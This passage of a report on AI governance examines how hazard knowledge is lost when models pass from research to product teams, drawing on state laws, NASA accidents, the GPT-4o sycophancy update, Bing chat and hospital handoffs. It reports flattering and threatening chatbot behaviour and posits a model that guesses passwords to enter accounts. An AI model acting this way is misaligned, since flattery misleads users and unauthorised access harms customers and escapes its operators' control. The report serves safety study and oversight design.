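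New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same internal-use duties from January 1, 2027, and it doesn't define "extensively" either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act covers only frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

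The two laws still differ in how regulators learn about a problem. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, though both require a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, so the department will know which companies to ask. California has no register, but its law protects employees who report dangers, and New York's does not. For an internal model, an employee may be a regulator's only source of information other than the developer.

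A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million in either state, and later ones up to $3 million in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These fines are small for companies of this size, so the laws probably depend more on publicity and employees' reports than on them.

### What company frameworks add

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. This makes its promises about internal use enforceable, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. The law does not define extensive use, so a company's own definition may fill the gap for now.

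Many thresholds in company frameworks depend on what a model can do rather than who can use it. The 2025 versions that Pistillo examines include thresholds for automating AI research. OpenAI's covers a model's ability to accelerate that research, including by improving itself. One of Anthropic's is met if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and one of Google's if it could replace a whole team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost.

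Thresholds like these suit internal models, because a company can use a model to speed up its research without releasing anything. But a threshold doesn't by itself determine when staff must run the tests. If they test only the version intended for release, their colleagues may already have used an earlier version for months.

OpenAI treats internal deployment as a stage between research and external deployment. It required GPT-6 Astra to pass a release gate before staff could use it widely, though some staff had already worked with the model under restrictions. Such early use is hard to avoid because it is one of the ways a company learns what to test.

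### Three versions of Heron

Suppose Heron's developer is large enough to be covered by both state laws, has staff in New York and the EU, and has signed the EU code. It trained Heron with more than 10^26 operations. A dozen of the company's researchers now use an unreleased version to look for better training methods, every employee has a coding agent built on Heron, and the public can try a free chatbot labeled "experimental preview".

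| Marker or rule | Research model | Coding agent | Free preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | No | No | Yes |
| Payment or marketing | No | No | Free, but probably promoted |
| Use inside the company | By a few people | By everyone | Probably, before launch |
| Power to act on outside systems | Depends on its sandbox | Usually | Depends on its tools |
| EU AI Act | Disputed; exempt if used only for science | Probably covered | Covered |
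| EU code of practice | Lifecycle duties if the Act covers the model | Probably lifecycle duties; Model Report disputed | Lifecycle duties and Model Report |
| California's SB 53 | Internal-risk framework and confidential summaries; assessment before use if "extensive" | Framework, summaries and almost certainly an assessment before extensive use | Public report before launch |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
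| OpenAI's three stages, if applied here | Containment in a sandbox | Testing and close monitoring | Rules for external deployment |

The research model is the hardest case under EU law. Its purpose is to improve a product, so the scientific exclusion probably does not apply. Pistillo's reading is that the Act applies because the researchers have put the model to use, while Huxiu's is that the company has never placed it on the market. The company could also argue that the work is not essential to anything it currently sells. The case for exemption would be much stronger if the same researchers studied only how models deceive people, using a model they had built for that purpose.

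The coding agent is easier to classify, but outsiders can see little of it. It writes software for products that customers use, so it is essential to those products in the Commission's sense. In California, its use by every employee would be "extensive" under almost any definition. The company would still not have to publish a report on the agent itself, and a customer might never learn that the agent had written part of the product.

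Calling a preview experimental makes little difference to whether it counts as deployment. Under the EU AI Act, a model can be placed on the market even if it is free, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's examples include a chatbot on a website. In California, a preview counts as deployment because the company is making the model available to third parties. If California's SB 53 had been in force when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model had been above the law's computing threshold, Google would probably have had to publish a report before the launch, even though it called the model experimental.

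Now suppose the dozen researchers give their model unrestricted internet access. The model still has the same users, and the company has not released or sold it, so the first three markers do not change. The EU code comes closest to using the fourth marker, because giving a model new tools can require the company to reassess it, but only if the Act covers that model. In California, the company's own framework determines whether the change needs a new assessment, and the state may not hear about it until the next quarterly summary.

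## How hazards are lost at the handoff

A handoff is the transfer of a model, and of what people know about it, from one group to another. If a dozen researchers connect their copy of Heron to the internet, much of their company may know as little about it as the regulators do. The researchers have seen what the model tried to do and which of its mistakes worried them, but the colleagues who later turn it into a product receive a checkpoint, some test results and perhaps a short document. The company has no way to copy the researchers' knowledge as exactly as it can copy the checkpoint.

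Organization theorists have described several ways in which such knowledge gets lost, and most of them don't require anyone to lie or be careless.

### Conclusions without their evidence

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described a process they called uncertainty absorption, in which people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The next group doesn't see the evidence or the first group's doubts about it, so the conclusion looks more certain than it is.

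Suppose a safety researcher holds 300 test conversations with Heron about self-harm and reports no dangerous answers. A manager preparing for the launch meeting shortens this to "self-harm: passed", leaving out the number of conversations and the fact that they were all short and in English. Even if those conversations were typical of real use, the true failure rate could be about 1%, because a model that fails that often would still get through 300 conversations without a failure about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If customers hold a million such conversations a month, that rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers a month.

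The people at the launch meeting cannot tell from the word "passed" what doubts the researcher had about a result. They can trust it or go back to the researcher, and with forty results to get through they will mostly trust it. Whoever decides what counts as a pass therefore has a great deal of influence over the launch. Companies still need summaries, since nobody could approve a model by reading every transcript, but the person who shortens a report may not know which doubts will matter later.

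NASA made this kind of conversion a formal step. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers had to find each component of the space shuttle an "Acceptable Risk" before a launch, and routinely turned technical uncertainty into certainty to do so. The engineers responsible for the booster rockets knew that the boosters worked but not why they worked as they did, yet the boosters received the same official label as a component the engineers understood completely.

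### Words, meanings and interests

Passing on all the evidence does not always solve the problem, because specialists may read the same evidence differently. In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), the management scholar Paul Carlile distinguished three kinds of boundary between groups of specialists. At a syntactic boundary, the groups need shared words. At a semantic boundary they also need shared meanings, and at a pragmatic boundary they need shared interests too.

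Differences in vocabulary are the easiest problem to fix. Data scientists often use "performance" to mean the accuracy of a model's predictions, while many software engineers use it to mean response time. If Heron's researchers warn of poor performance in long conversations, an engineer might try to speed up the answers. A glossary or a brief discussion would clear up the misunderstanding.

A difference in meaning is harder to notice, because both groups use the same words and believe they agree. Carlile (2004), in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, gives "price" and "specification" as examples of terms that work well until something new changes what matters about them. Heron's evaluators might take "a long conversation" to mean twenty exchanges, as it did with earlier models. But if the product team has just given Heron a memory, some users may continue one conversation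 for weeks. Everyone could then agree that Heron is safe in long conversations, although nobody has tested the kind the product now allows.

Something similar happened at NASA in 2003, when insulating foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The mission team could treat the strike as a danger to the crew or as a problem for the flight schedule. In *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, Dunbar and Garud found that these two criteria made the event hard to categorize during the flight. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing the crew.

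Groups can also disagree even when they fully understand each other. A researcher may want another month to study a fault in Heron, while a product manager has promised a customer access next week. A longer report will not settle this, since the manager already believes the researcher. One of them has to give something up, or someone above them has to choose. Carlile argued that companies get into difficulty when they respond to a conflict of interests by merely transferring information.

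His example is the market for passenger jet engines. In the 1990s General Electric began selling engines at cost and earning its money from servicing them, so it needed engines that were easy to service. It brought maintenance workers together with design engineers and let the maintenance workers press for design changes. Its rival Pratt & Whitney also saw the value of servicing and bought service companies, but it mostly lost money when it serviced its own engines. It had acquired people with the right knowledge but gave them no say in engine design.

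An AI developer could make the same mistake by hiring safety researchers, or requiring a report at each handoff, without changing how it makes launch decisions. Carlile used the jet-engine story to illustrate the framework, and one comparison made with hindsight can't show how often the framework is right. But the framework does help explain why better documents sometimes change nothing.

### How divided work hides a problem

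Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's structure keeps people from understanding what happens in other parts of it, even when nobody is concealing anything. In a large organization, staff cannot watch one another's work, and each specialty has its own language. Rules that require people to share information widely can make this worse, because documents pile up and colleagues stop reading them.

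Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping. They advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. It was 36°F at liftoff, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

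The presidential commission on the Challenger accident blamed managers for not passing the engineers' concerns up the hierarchy. Vaughan examined NASA's rules and records and concluded that the managers had followed the rules. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that people within NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but the agency's structure obscured how serious it was. Reviewers questioned the engineers aggressively before each launch but depended on them for information. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests.

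The final discussion, on the evening before the launch, was a conference call without video among 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The Thiokol group left the line to talk privately, and its managers overruled the engineers, then returned to the call and recommended launching. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites were expecting a cancellation.

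Nobody on the call before the Challenger launch had put together the evidence they needed, although it already existed. After the accident, two investigators compared temperature and O-ring damage across all previous launches and found a clear relationship.

Critics of Vaughan's account argue that managers who put the crew's safety first would have listened to the engineers who knew the seals best. This is a reasonable objection to using structural secrecy as a complete explanation. Structural secrecy can explain why people elsewhere in NASA did not see the danger, but it is less convincing for managers who had heard the warning that same evening and rejected it.

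With Heron, the hazard might come from two facts that different groups know. The training team knows that the model sometimes guesses passwords when it reaches a login screen. A product team is building a service in which Heron works overnight with access to a customer's computers. Each fact may seem unremarkable to the people who know it, and only someone who knows both would see the danger, even though both may be in documents that anyone at the company can open.

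### When the tested version is not the shipped one

Knowledge can also reach the right people but be about the wrong system, since a product includes more than its model checkpoint. If six features of Heron, such as its tools and memory, can each be on or off, the product has 64 possible versions. If those features affect one another, a team that tests only one version learns little about the rest.

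Suppose testers examine Heron with its memory off, and the product team switches the memory on a week later. The test report is still accurate about the version they examined. But the report and the product both use the name "Heron", so a manager could easily assume that the results still apply. This is why operational safety discipline requires people to know exactly which configuration they are running.

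Several small changes can also add up to a large one. If Heron's testers could detect an increase in flattery only when it was at least five points on some scale, three changes that each added three points would all pass when tested separately. If their effects add up, the combined model would be nine points worse, and only a test of the combination would reveal it.

### What researchers found in machine-learning teams

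The best-known study of handoffs between model builders and product engineers, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It draws on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organizations. Most of them worked outside the largest technology companies, typically on models that made predictions as one part of a larger product.

Many of the model teams tested only their model's accuracy and took no responsibility for testing the whole product. In several organizations the product team had not planned to test it either, so no one was responsible for finding faults that appeared only when the model and the product were combined. Some companies left the testing to a quality department that had never tested a product with machine learning in it.

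Configuration change was common too. Model teams often built a model on data from the product team without knowing what data it would receive in production. The model then performed well in tests but poorly there. Some product teams supplied a single snapshot of data and did not understand why the model team would need more later.

Model builders also had trouble getting feedback about problems. Only 11 of the 28 organizations automatically collected any data on how their products behaved in use, and their model teams could not always see it. Four participants relied on product staff to tell them about problems, but others doubted that product staff knew enough about data science to give useful feedback. Because of poor documentation, one organization lost knowledge about a model, and even the model itself, when people left.

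Nahar and colleagues interviewed few managers and no clients, and in several organizations they heard from only one person. They recorded frustrations and practices, not harm to users. The companies that now build the largest models monitor them far more closely than most of these organizations did, so the figures do not describe OpenAI or Google today. The gap in responsibility for the whole product may still exist, because it comes from dividing the work rather than from the kind of model. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study in the semiconductor industry, builds on the same categories of problem. It also notes that communicating across specialties adds to mental load and can take effort away from development, which may be one reason that handoff documents are often thin.

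In *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026) studied a Norwegian banking and insurance company of about 2,300 employees, which had chosen structural ambidexterity. A temporary team of seven was building an AI tool to read documents in insurance cases. A permanent team of about ten ran the case-handling system and would later own the tool. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers conducted 18 interviews and observed each team for ten days.

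The innovation team worked on the project full time, but the permanent team had not included it in its plans. One member of the permanent team thought that, with luck, they might spend a tenth of their time on AI. The innovation team had to wait for the permanent team to approve its code, and its members wrote that the collaboration sometimes felt like "a cold shoulder". In Carlile's terms, the two teams had different interests, and regular meetings between their product managers did little to change those interests.

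Despite the meetings, someone connected an AI component to an application that advisers used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions before the two teams' developers had spoken directly. The permanent team later moved to the floor just below the innovation team, but one of its members noticed no improvement. Stray and colleagues concluded that the individuals who depend on each other need to sit together.

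The company's data scientists wrote in Python, but its security rules and standards existed only for Java. Reviewers rejected at least one AI system after it was complete in Python, and it had to be rewritten in Java. For safety purposes, a rewritten program is a new configuration, so tests of the Python version would not automatically hold for it. Developers and data scientists also disagreed about when a task was done. Developers thought it was done once data moved through the system, but that was when data scientists began asking whether the results were good enough.

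The researchers stopped collecting data before the permanent team took over the tool. Their study shows how a handoff can come under strain months in advance, but not whether anyone lost knowledge of a hazard during the handoff itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these processes occurred in OpenAI's launch of a flattering version of GPT-4o. The company published two accounts of the launch. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

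Engineers first made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, which were meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI explained that its staff often test such changes one at a time and then combine them. This time the combination, which included the new signal from users' ratings, led to sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. In some cases the memory feature made the problem worse.

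This is partly a case of configuration change, since OpenAI tested the individual adjustments on models it never shipped. But it also evaluated the combined model before launch, so something else must explain why those evaluations did not stop the launch.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests without live users, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. But none of the tests it used before a launch tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already discouraged it. The term "structural secrecy" may overstate the problem, because anyone could read the Model Spec and OpenAI may simply not have finished the test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on such tests and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

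OpenAI then A/B tested the best few candidates on a small share of users. One candidate, known internally as HH, outperformed the others, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. That was good evidence that people liked HH at first, but OpenAI treated it as evidence that the update was good for them. This is uncertainty absorption, because the test's limits had been lost by the time the company weighed the result. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

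Before the launch, experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some thought it "felt" slightly off, and their doubts did reach the people deciding whether to launch. OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with positive results because of subjective doubts alone, and it launched. The programmer Simon Willison considered this the biggest mistake in the episode.

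The accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy was not explicitly part of its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

If OpenAI's version is complete, the two groups lacked a shared word for the problem. "Tone" suggests a matter of taste, whereas "sycophancy" would have identified a behavior the Model Spec discouraged. If the people who approved the launch had read the Slack discussion, they had the right word and decided against the testers anyway, which is closer to a conflict of interests. The discussion may also never have left the channel, which would be structural secrecy, much like when Thiokol's engineers raised objections while their side of the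 telephone line was muted.

Thiokol's engineers lost the argument against launching *Challenger* partly because they could not produce figures to support their fear. Vaughan argued that when a launch is unprecedented and experts want to stop it, their observations and intuition should count even without figures. OpenAI reached a similar view after its own launch.

The research that OpenAI had not yet brought into its launch process also contained a warning. In fall 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it was a reason to be wary of a version that brought people back more often, a result that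 had counted as a success in HH's A/B test. This is the clearest example of Carlile's semantic boundary in the case, because two groups interpreted the same behavior in opposite ways.

In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested a model that predated ChatGPT with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff were then debating Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Yet in early 2025 the team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

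OpenAI released HH on April 24 and 25. The company had expected users to find the update fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance and said little in the release notes. Over the weekend, users posted examples of HH's absurd praise, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to go back to an earlier version.

The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI called its behavior more balanced, but Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A rollback is supposed to restore a configuration known to be safe, but this one restored a version that was only less bad, and hundreds of millions of people used it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced this model with GPT-5, which was less validating and, outside psychiatrists found, better at detecting mental health problems.

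OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise about qualitative evidence most directly addresses the decision that went wrong, but its effect depends on how managers respond when a tester has a bad feeling about a model that users like.

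### The simpler explanation

Commercial pressure could explain much of this even if no knowledge was lost, because OpenAI may have heard the warning and chosen growth anyway. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, came from consumer technology companies, and in early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to measure how often people used the chatbot. Some researchers wondered why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it.

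The choice of GG is the strongest evidence for this explanation. By then OpenAI knew about the flattery, so that knowledge had not been lost between teams. It accepted this fault and kept GG because going back further would have meant giving up improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Those improvements also helped users, so the motive wasn't purely commercial.

Later events at OpenAI are weaker evidence. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that growth mattered six months after the update, but it doesn't show that OpenAI launched the update in April because of growth. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watched whether users returned as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

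Pressure does not by itself explain why evaluations of behavior looked good before the launch, or why the testers had no measurements to support their doubts. It might explain both indirectly, if it led the company to focus on tests of intelligence and popularity and leave tests of sycophancy for later. Vaughan found something like this at NASA, where schedule pressure affected how engineers and managers saw a problem before they consciously weighed safety against cost. If this happened at the company, pressure and lost knowledge are compatible explanations, because pressure helps determine which knowledge a company produces.

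Most likely, poor tests and differing understandings of the same terms left the testers with a weak case, and commercial incentives made that case easier to set aside. The records of the launch decision could show whether this is right. If the people who approved HH had read the testers' examples and the findings on heavy use, commercial pressure would be the better explanation. If they had seen only a line reporting mixed impressions, the handoff would be more to blame.

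### Bing chat, a handoff between companies

GPT-4o's researchers, testers and product managers worked for the same company, but a model can also pass from one company to another, as when Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, in 2023. In long conversations, the new chatbot made threatening comments and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him.

A warning can be lost between two companies in all the ways it can be lost inside one. Staff at the receiving company can't walk over to the people who trained the model, and each company has its own secrets and customers to protect. Microsoft also put the model into a search engine, which was a new configuration. Without records of what OpenAI told Microsoft, though, it is impossible to know whether a warning got lost between them or whether neither company had tested conversations long enough to produce one.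 If neither had, the problem was a gap in testing that a better handoff could not have filled.

The episode started a discussion among OpenAI's staff about misaligned models and how they might manipulate people. Over the next two years, OpenAI had to retain what they had learned while it hired rapidly and introduced new models. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

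## Ways to carry knowledge of hazards across the handoff

A company can keep knowledge of hazards across the handoff by training people to hand over better, recording more of what they know, moving some of them along with the model, or changing how it makes launch decisions. No AI developer has published measurements of whether any of these methods reduces how much of this knowledge the company loses. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every shift change and researchers can count the mistakes that follow.

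### Structured handoffs in hospitals

I-PASS is a fixed order for handing off a patient from one doctor to another. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what still needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards in nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors for six months, trained the junior doctors, and counted again in the same months a year later. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each possible error without knowing which period it came from.

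Errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions. Handoffs took almost exactly as long as before. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients in the second period were healthier.

All nine hospitals adopted I-PASS, so the study had no comparison group, and other improvements made that year could have contributed to the drop in errors. Handoffs improved at every hospital, but errors fell significantly at only six.

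*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives a rating of moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. The rating was raised from low partly because the theory behind I-PASS is strong and similar methods have worked in aviation. Almost all of the favorable evidence came from the people who developed I-PASS, and neither of the two randomized trials found a significant benefit for patients.

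One of those trials was in six intensive care units for children in Argentina. Doctors followed the format much more closely after training, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 incidents per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS. The margin of error includes a reduction of up to 26%, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

The reviewers also describe a German trial of a different checklist, which intensive care doctors received on a tablet with only brief instructions. The checklist made no significant difference to deaths, readmissions or length of stay. Starmer and colleagues had combined their format with a workshop, role-play, feedback from observers and a publicity campaign, and they could not tell which parts mattered. An AI developer that copied only the five headings would be closer to repeating the German trial.

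### How far medicine resembles model development

A model's move from research to product is more like a patient's move from the emergency department to a ward than like a change of shift. At a change of shift, both doctors have similar training and do the same job, and the patient stays on the same ward. Hilligoss and Cohen (2013), in *The unappreciated challenges of between-unit handoffs*, explain why moves between units are harder. The two units belong to different professions and have unequal power, and their staff seldom meet, may not know each other, and do not know how busy the other unit is.

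Responsibility for the patient and control over the patient also pass at different times. Similarly, a product team at an AI developer may be responsible for Heron's behavior while the post-training team is still changing the model. Hilligoss and Cohen's article is conceptual, so it gives no estimate of how much these difficulties reduce the value of a structured handoff. The federal reviewers looked only at handoffs within a unit.

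Hospitals can also learn from their handoffs faster than AI developers can, because they make thousands a year and errors often show up within days. An AI developer makes only a few major handoffs, and the people harmed by an error may be strangers who never report it.

Repeating the warning back should still help, because it takes almost no effort and shows where the two sides understand the warning differently. If a product manager told Heron's evaluators, "So it's safe in long conversations, even ones that last for weeks," an evaluator who had tested conversations of twenty exchanges would object at once. But it can't settle a conflict of interests, since a manager can repeat a warning accurately and launch the product anyway.

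### Documents for the public and for the receiving team

A system card mainly serves outsiders. It lets customers, researchers and regulators compare a developer's claims with its tests, but it normally appears at launch, after the product team has made most of its choices. A developer also has good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker.

A hazard log is a working list of known hazards and what the company is doing about each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that organizations can link the log to a tracking system that assigns the necessary actions. They think AI developers are well placed to keep such logs because developers already publish evaluations and system cards. Those documents can supply information for a log, but publishing them doesn't assign anyone to act on the hazards.

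*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes putting a hazard log in the system card, with the safeguards against each hazard and the probability that it occurs for a given input. A receiving team can estimate how often each hazard will occur by multiplying that probability by the number of such inputs it expects. But staff may write less frankly if they know journalists will read the log, so it would be safer to keep a separate internal log and prepare the public card from it.

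England's National Health Service has standards designed for the receiving side. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the maker of a health IT system must give the hospital a safety report that includes any precautions the maker is leaving to the hospital. The hospital must then assess the risks of using the system in its own setting. For example, the hazard log in the software maker Concentric's *Clinical safety case report* (2025) marks ten to twelve hazards that the hospital must help control, depending on which other systems the hospital connects.

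A log like this addresses two of the losses found in machine-learning teams. It makes clear who is responsible for a hazard that appears only in the finished product, and the second assessment should catch changes in configuration. The NHS also requires a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's duties may include running hazard workshops and reviewing the log.

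In practice, most hospitals don't complete the paperwork. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organizations. Where the replies were complete enough to judge, only 17.3% of the digital tools in use had both the maker's report and the hospital's own assessment, and 70.1% had neither. The law requires both, but no central body checks. A missing document doesn't prove that a tool is unsafe, and the study didn't count harm to patients. But its figures suggest that a company can't rely on a rule about documents unless someone checks that people follow it.

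### Safety cases

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. The writer starts with a claim, such as "Heron will not enter accounts without permission while it works overnight," then lists the reasons for believing it and, under each reason, the test results or records that support it.

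This defends well against uncertainty absorption because the evidence stays attached to the conclusion. If the argument about Heron depends partly on a monitor that interrupts suspicious logins, and an engineer removes the monitor to save time, a reader can see which claim has lost its support, which they couldn't tell from the word "passed" in a launch summary.

Existing safety cases for AI have concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues object that this leaves out most of the method. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A safety case should therefore begin with development and continue until the company retires the system. This would help with handoffs, because researchers who start the safety case during training can record reasoning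 that they would struggle to reconstruct months later.

Feakins and colleagues also want a named "risk owner" to decide whether to accept any remaining risk. In their example, a developer uses human feedback to train a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. This training can also make the model more sycophantic, so the owner has to accept that side effect openly or pay for further work. If someone at OpenAI had been required to formally accept the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, the testers could at least have taken their doubts to that person.

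A more basic objection is that AI models change too much for the method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. A model's behavior varies with its prompts, and its risks shift when developers fine-tune it or connect it to new software. A safety case for Heron could be out of date within a week, which is a reason to write down what would invalidate it. A much shorter document can also record this.

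### A one-page hazard record

The record below covers the tendency of a model called Heron to guess passwords. Heron's researchers are handing the model to the team building the overnight service. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | When Heron reaches a login screen and has no password, it sometimes guesses one. |
| Evidence | It guessed in 18 of 300 test runs, or 6%. The true rate under test conditions is probably between 4% and 9%. Transcripts attached. |
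| Doubt | Every run lasted less than an hour. One tester thinks Heron guesses more often after repeated failures, but saw this in only four runs. |
| Tested configuration | Checkpoint 41, system prompt 3, browser on, memory off, no production monitor. |
| Precaution for the receiving team | Block all login pages that the customer has not approved. |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of the overnight service. The safety lead must countersign any decision to accept the risk. |
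| Reopen the question if | The checkpoint, prompt or tools change, tasks last longer than an hour, or Heron guesses a password in real use. |
| Owner's summary | "Heron may guess passwords. We will block unapproved pages. Nobody has tested a whole night." |

The overnight service runs for eight hours, so one of the conditions for reopening the question is already met before launch. Marsh can see this without reading any transcripts. If she expects 2,000 tasks a night to reach a login screen, she can also calculate that a 6% rate would mean about 120 guesses a night without the precaution, and possibly more if the tester is right.

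The doubt needs its own field because people usually cut it first when they shorten a report. Testers should be able to enter a doubt without attaching a number. The safety lead signs the form because Marsh has an incentive to launch on time that a form can't remove.

The record doesn't help with hazards nobody noticed. It also works only if Marsh's team reads it, which becomes less likely if it arrives with 200 other records. The company would need to put the few hazards that matter most to each product at the top, as an I-PASS handoff starts with how ill the patient is.

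### People who move with the model

A written record contains only what its author thought worth including. A researcher who joins the product team for a few months can answer questions that nobody thought to ask earlier, and may recognize that an odd user complaint describes something the model did during training. The researcher should join before the main product decisions and stay through the first weeks of public use, when unfamiliar reports arrive fastest.

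There is less evidence for moving people between teams than for structured handoffs. Stray and colleagues concluded from the Norwegian insurance company that people who depend on each other should sit together, but they studied one project and did not measure whether knowledge of hazards was lost. A transfer also takes a researcher away from work on the next model. Transfers should be short, because a researcher who stays may come to share the product team's assumptions, as embedded safety staff can.

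Joint review takes fewer resources, and it suits hazards that arise from two facts known to different groups. The product team describes each step its service will take, and the researchers recall what they have seen the model do in similar situations. When they reach the step where Heron opens a customer's accounting software, someone from training is likely to mention the passwords.

Both methods can fail as Pratt & Whitney's acquisitions did, by bringing in people with the right knowledge but giving them no influence. A transferred researcher therefore needs a say in the launch decision.

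### Release gates that count doubts

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative evidence block a launch. Testers' doubts can deserve that much weight even without measurements to support them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault, and that experienced testers doubt 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. They will doubt 30 faulty updates and 95 sound ones. Of those 125 updates, 24% are faulty, nearly five times the 5% rate among all updates.

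A good A/B result should lower the estimated chance that an update is faulty only if faulty updates tend to do worse in A/B tests. Users may like a flattering model at least as much as a sound one, and if they do, a good result is no evidence that the model isn't flattering. The people who approve releases should therefore treat doubts about a model and its test scores as evidence about different things, and should not automatically favor the scores because they are more precise.

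When testers suspect a fault but can't yet prove it, the company still has to respond. It could build a test for the suspected fault, limit the release, or have a named person accept the risk in writing. Any of these is better than asking the testers to prove the fault exists within a few days.

The gate should also apply to the exact version that customers will get. Before launch, staff can compare its checkpoint, system prompt, tools and safeguards with those listed in each hazard record. They then repeat only the tests that depend on something that differs, because repeating every test after every change would be too slow for a product that changes weekly. Staff should also run a broad set of tests on the final combination, since small changes can add up.

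### Ritual, test-passing and delay

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what a company has already decided. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticized safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair defense of the method, but the objection is about how companies will use it, and the NHS figures support the critics on that point.

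Training may not prevent ritual either. The federal reviewers describe research on SBAR, another format for medical communication, that found large improvements in adherence to the format only in classrooms. Improvements on real wards were small to moderate.

Release gates create a different problem, because teams that must pass a test will get better at passing it. They may train the model on similar questions, so that its score improves more than its behavior. Keeping some tests secret from the training team helps, as does adding new ones for each release. Staff will also learn to write fewer or vaguer entries in the hazard log if each new entry might delay a launch. A company can check for this by asking, after every post-launch incident, whether someone had known about the hazard, whether it was in the log, and whether the receiving team had seen it.

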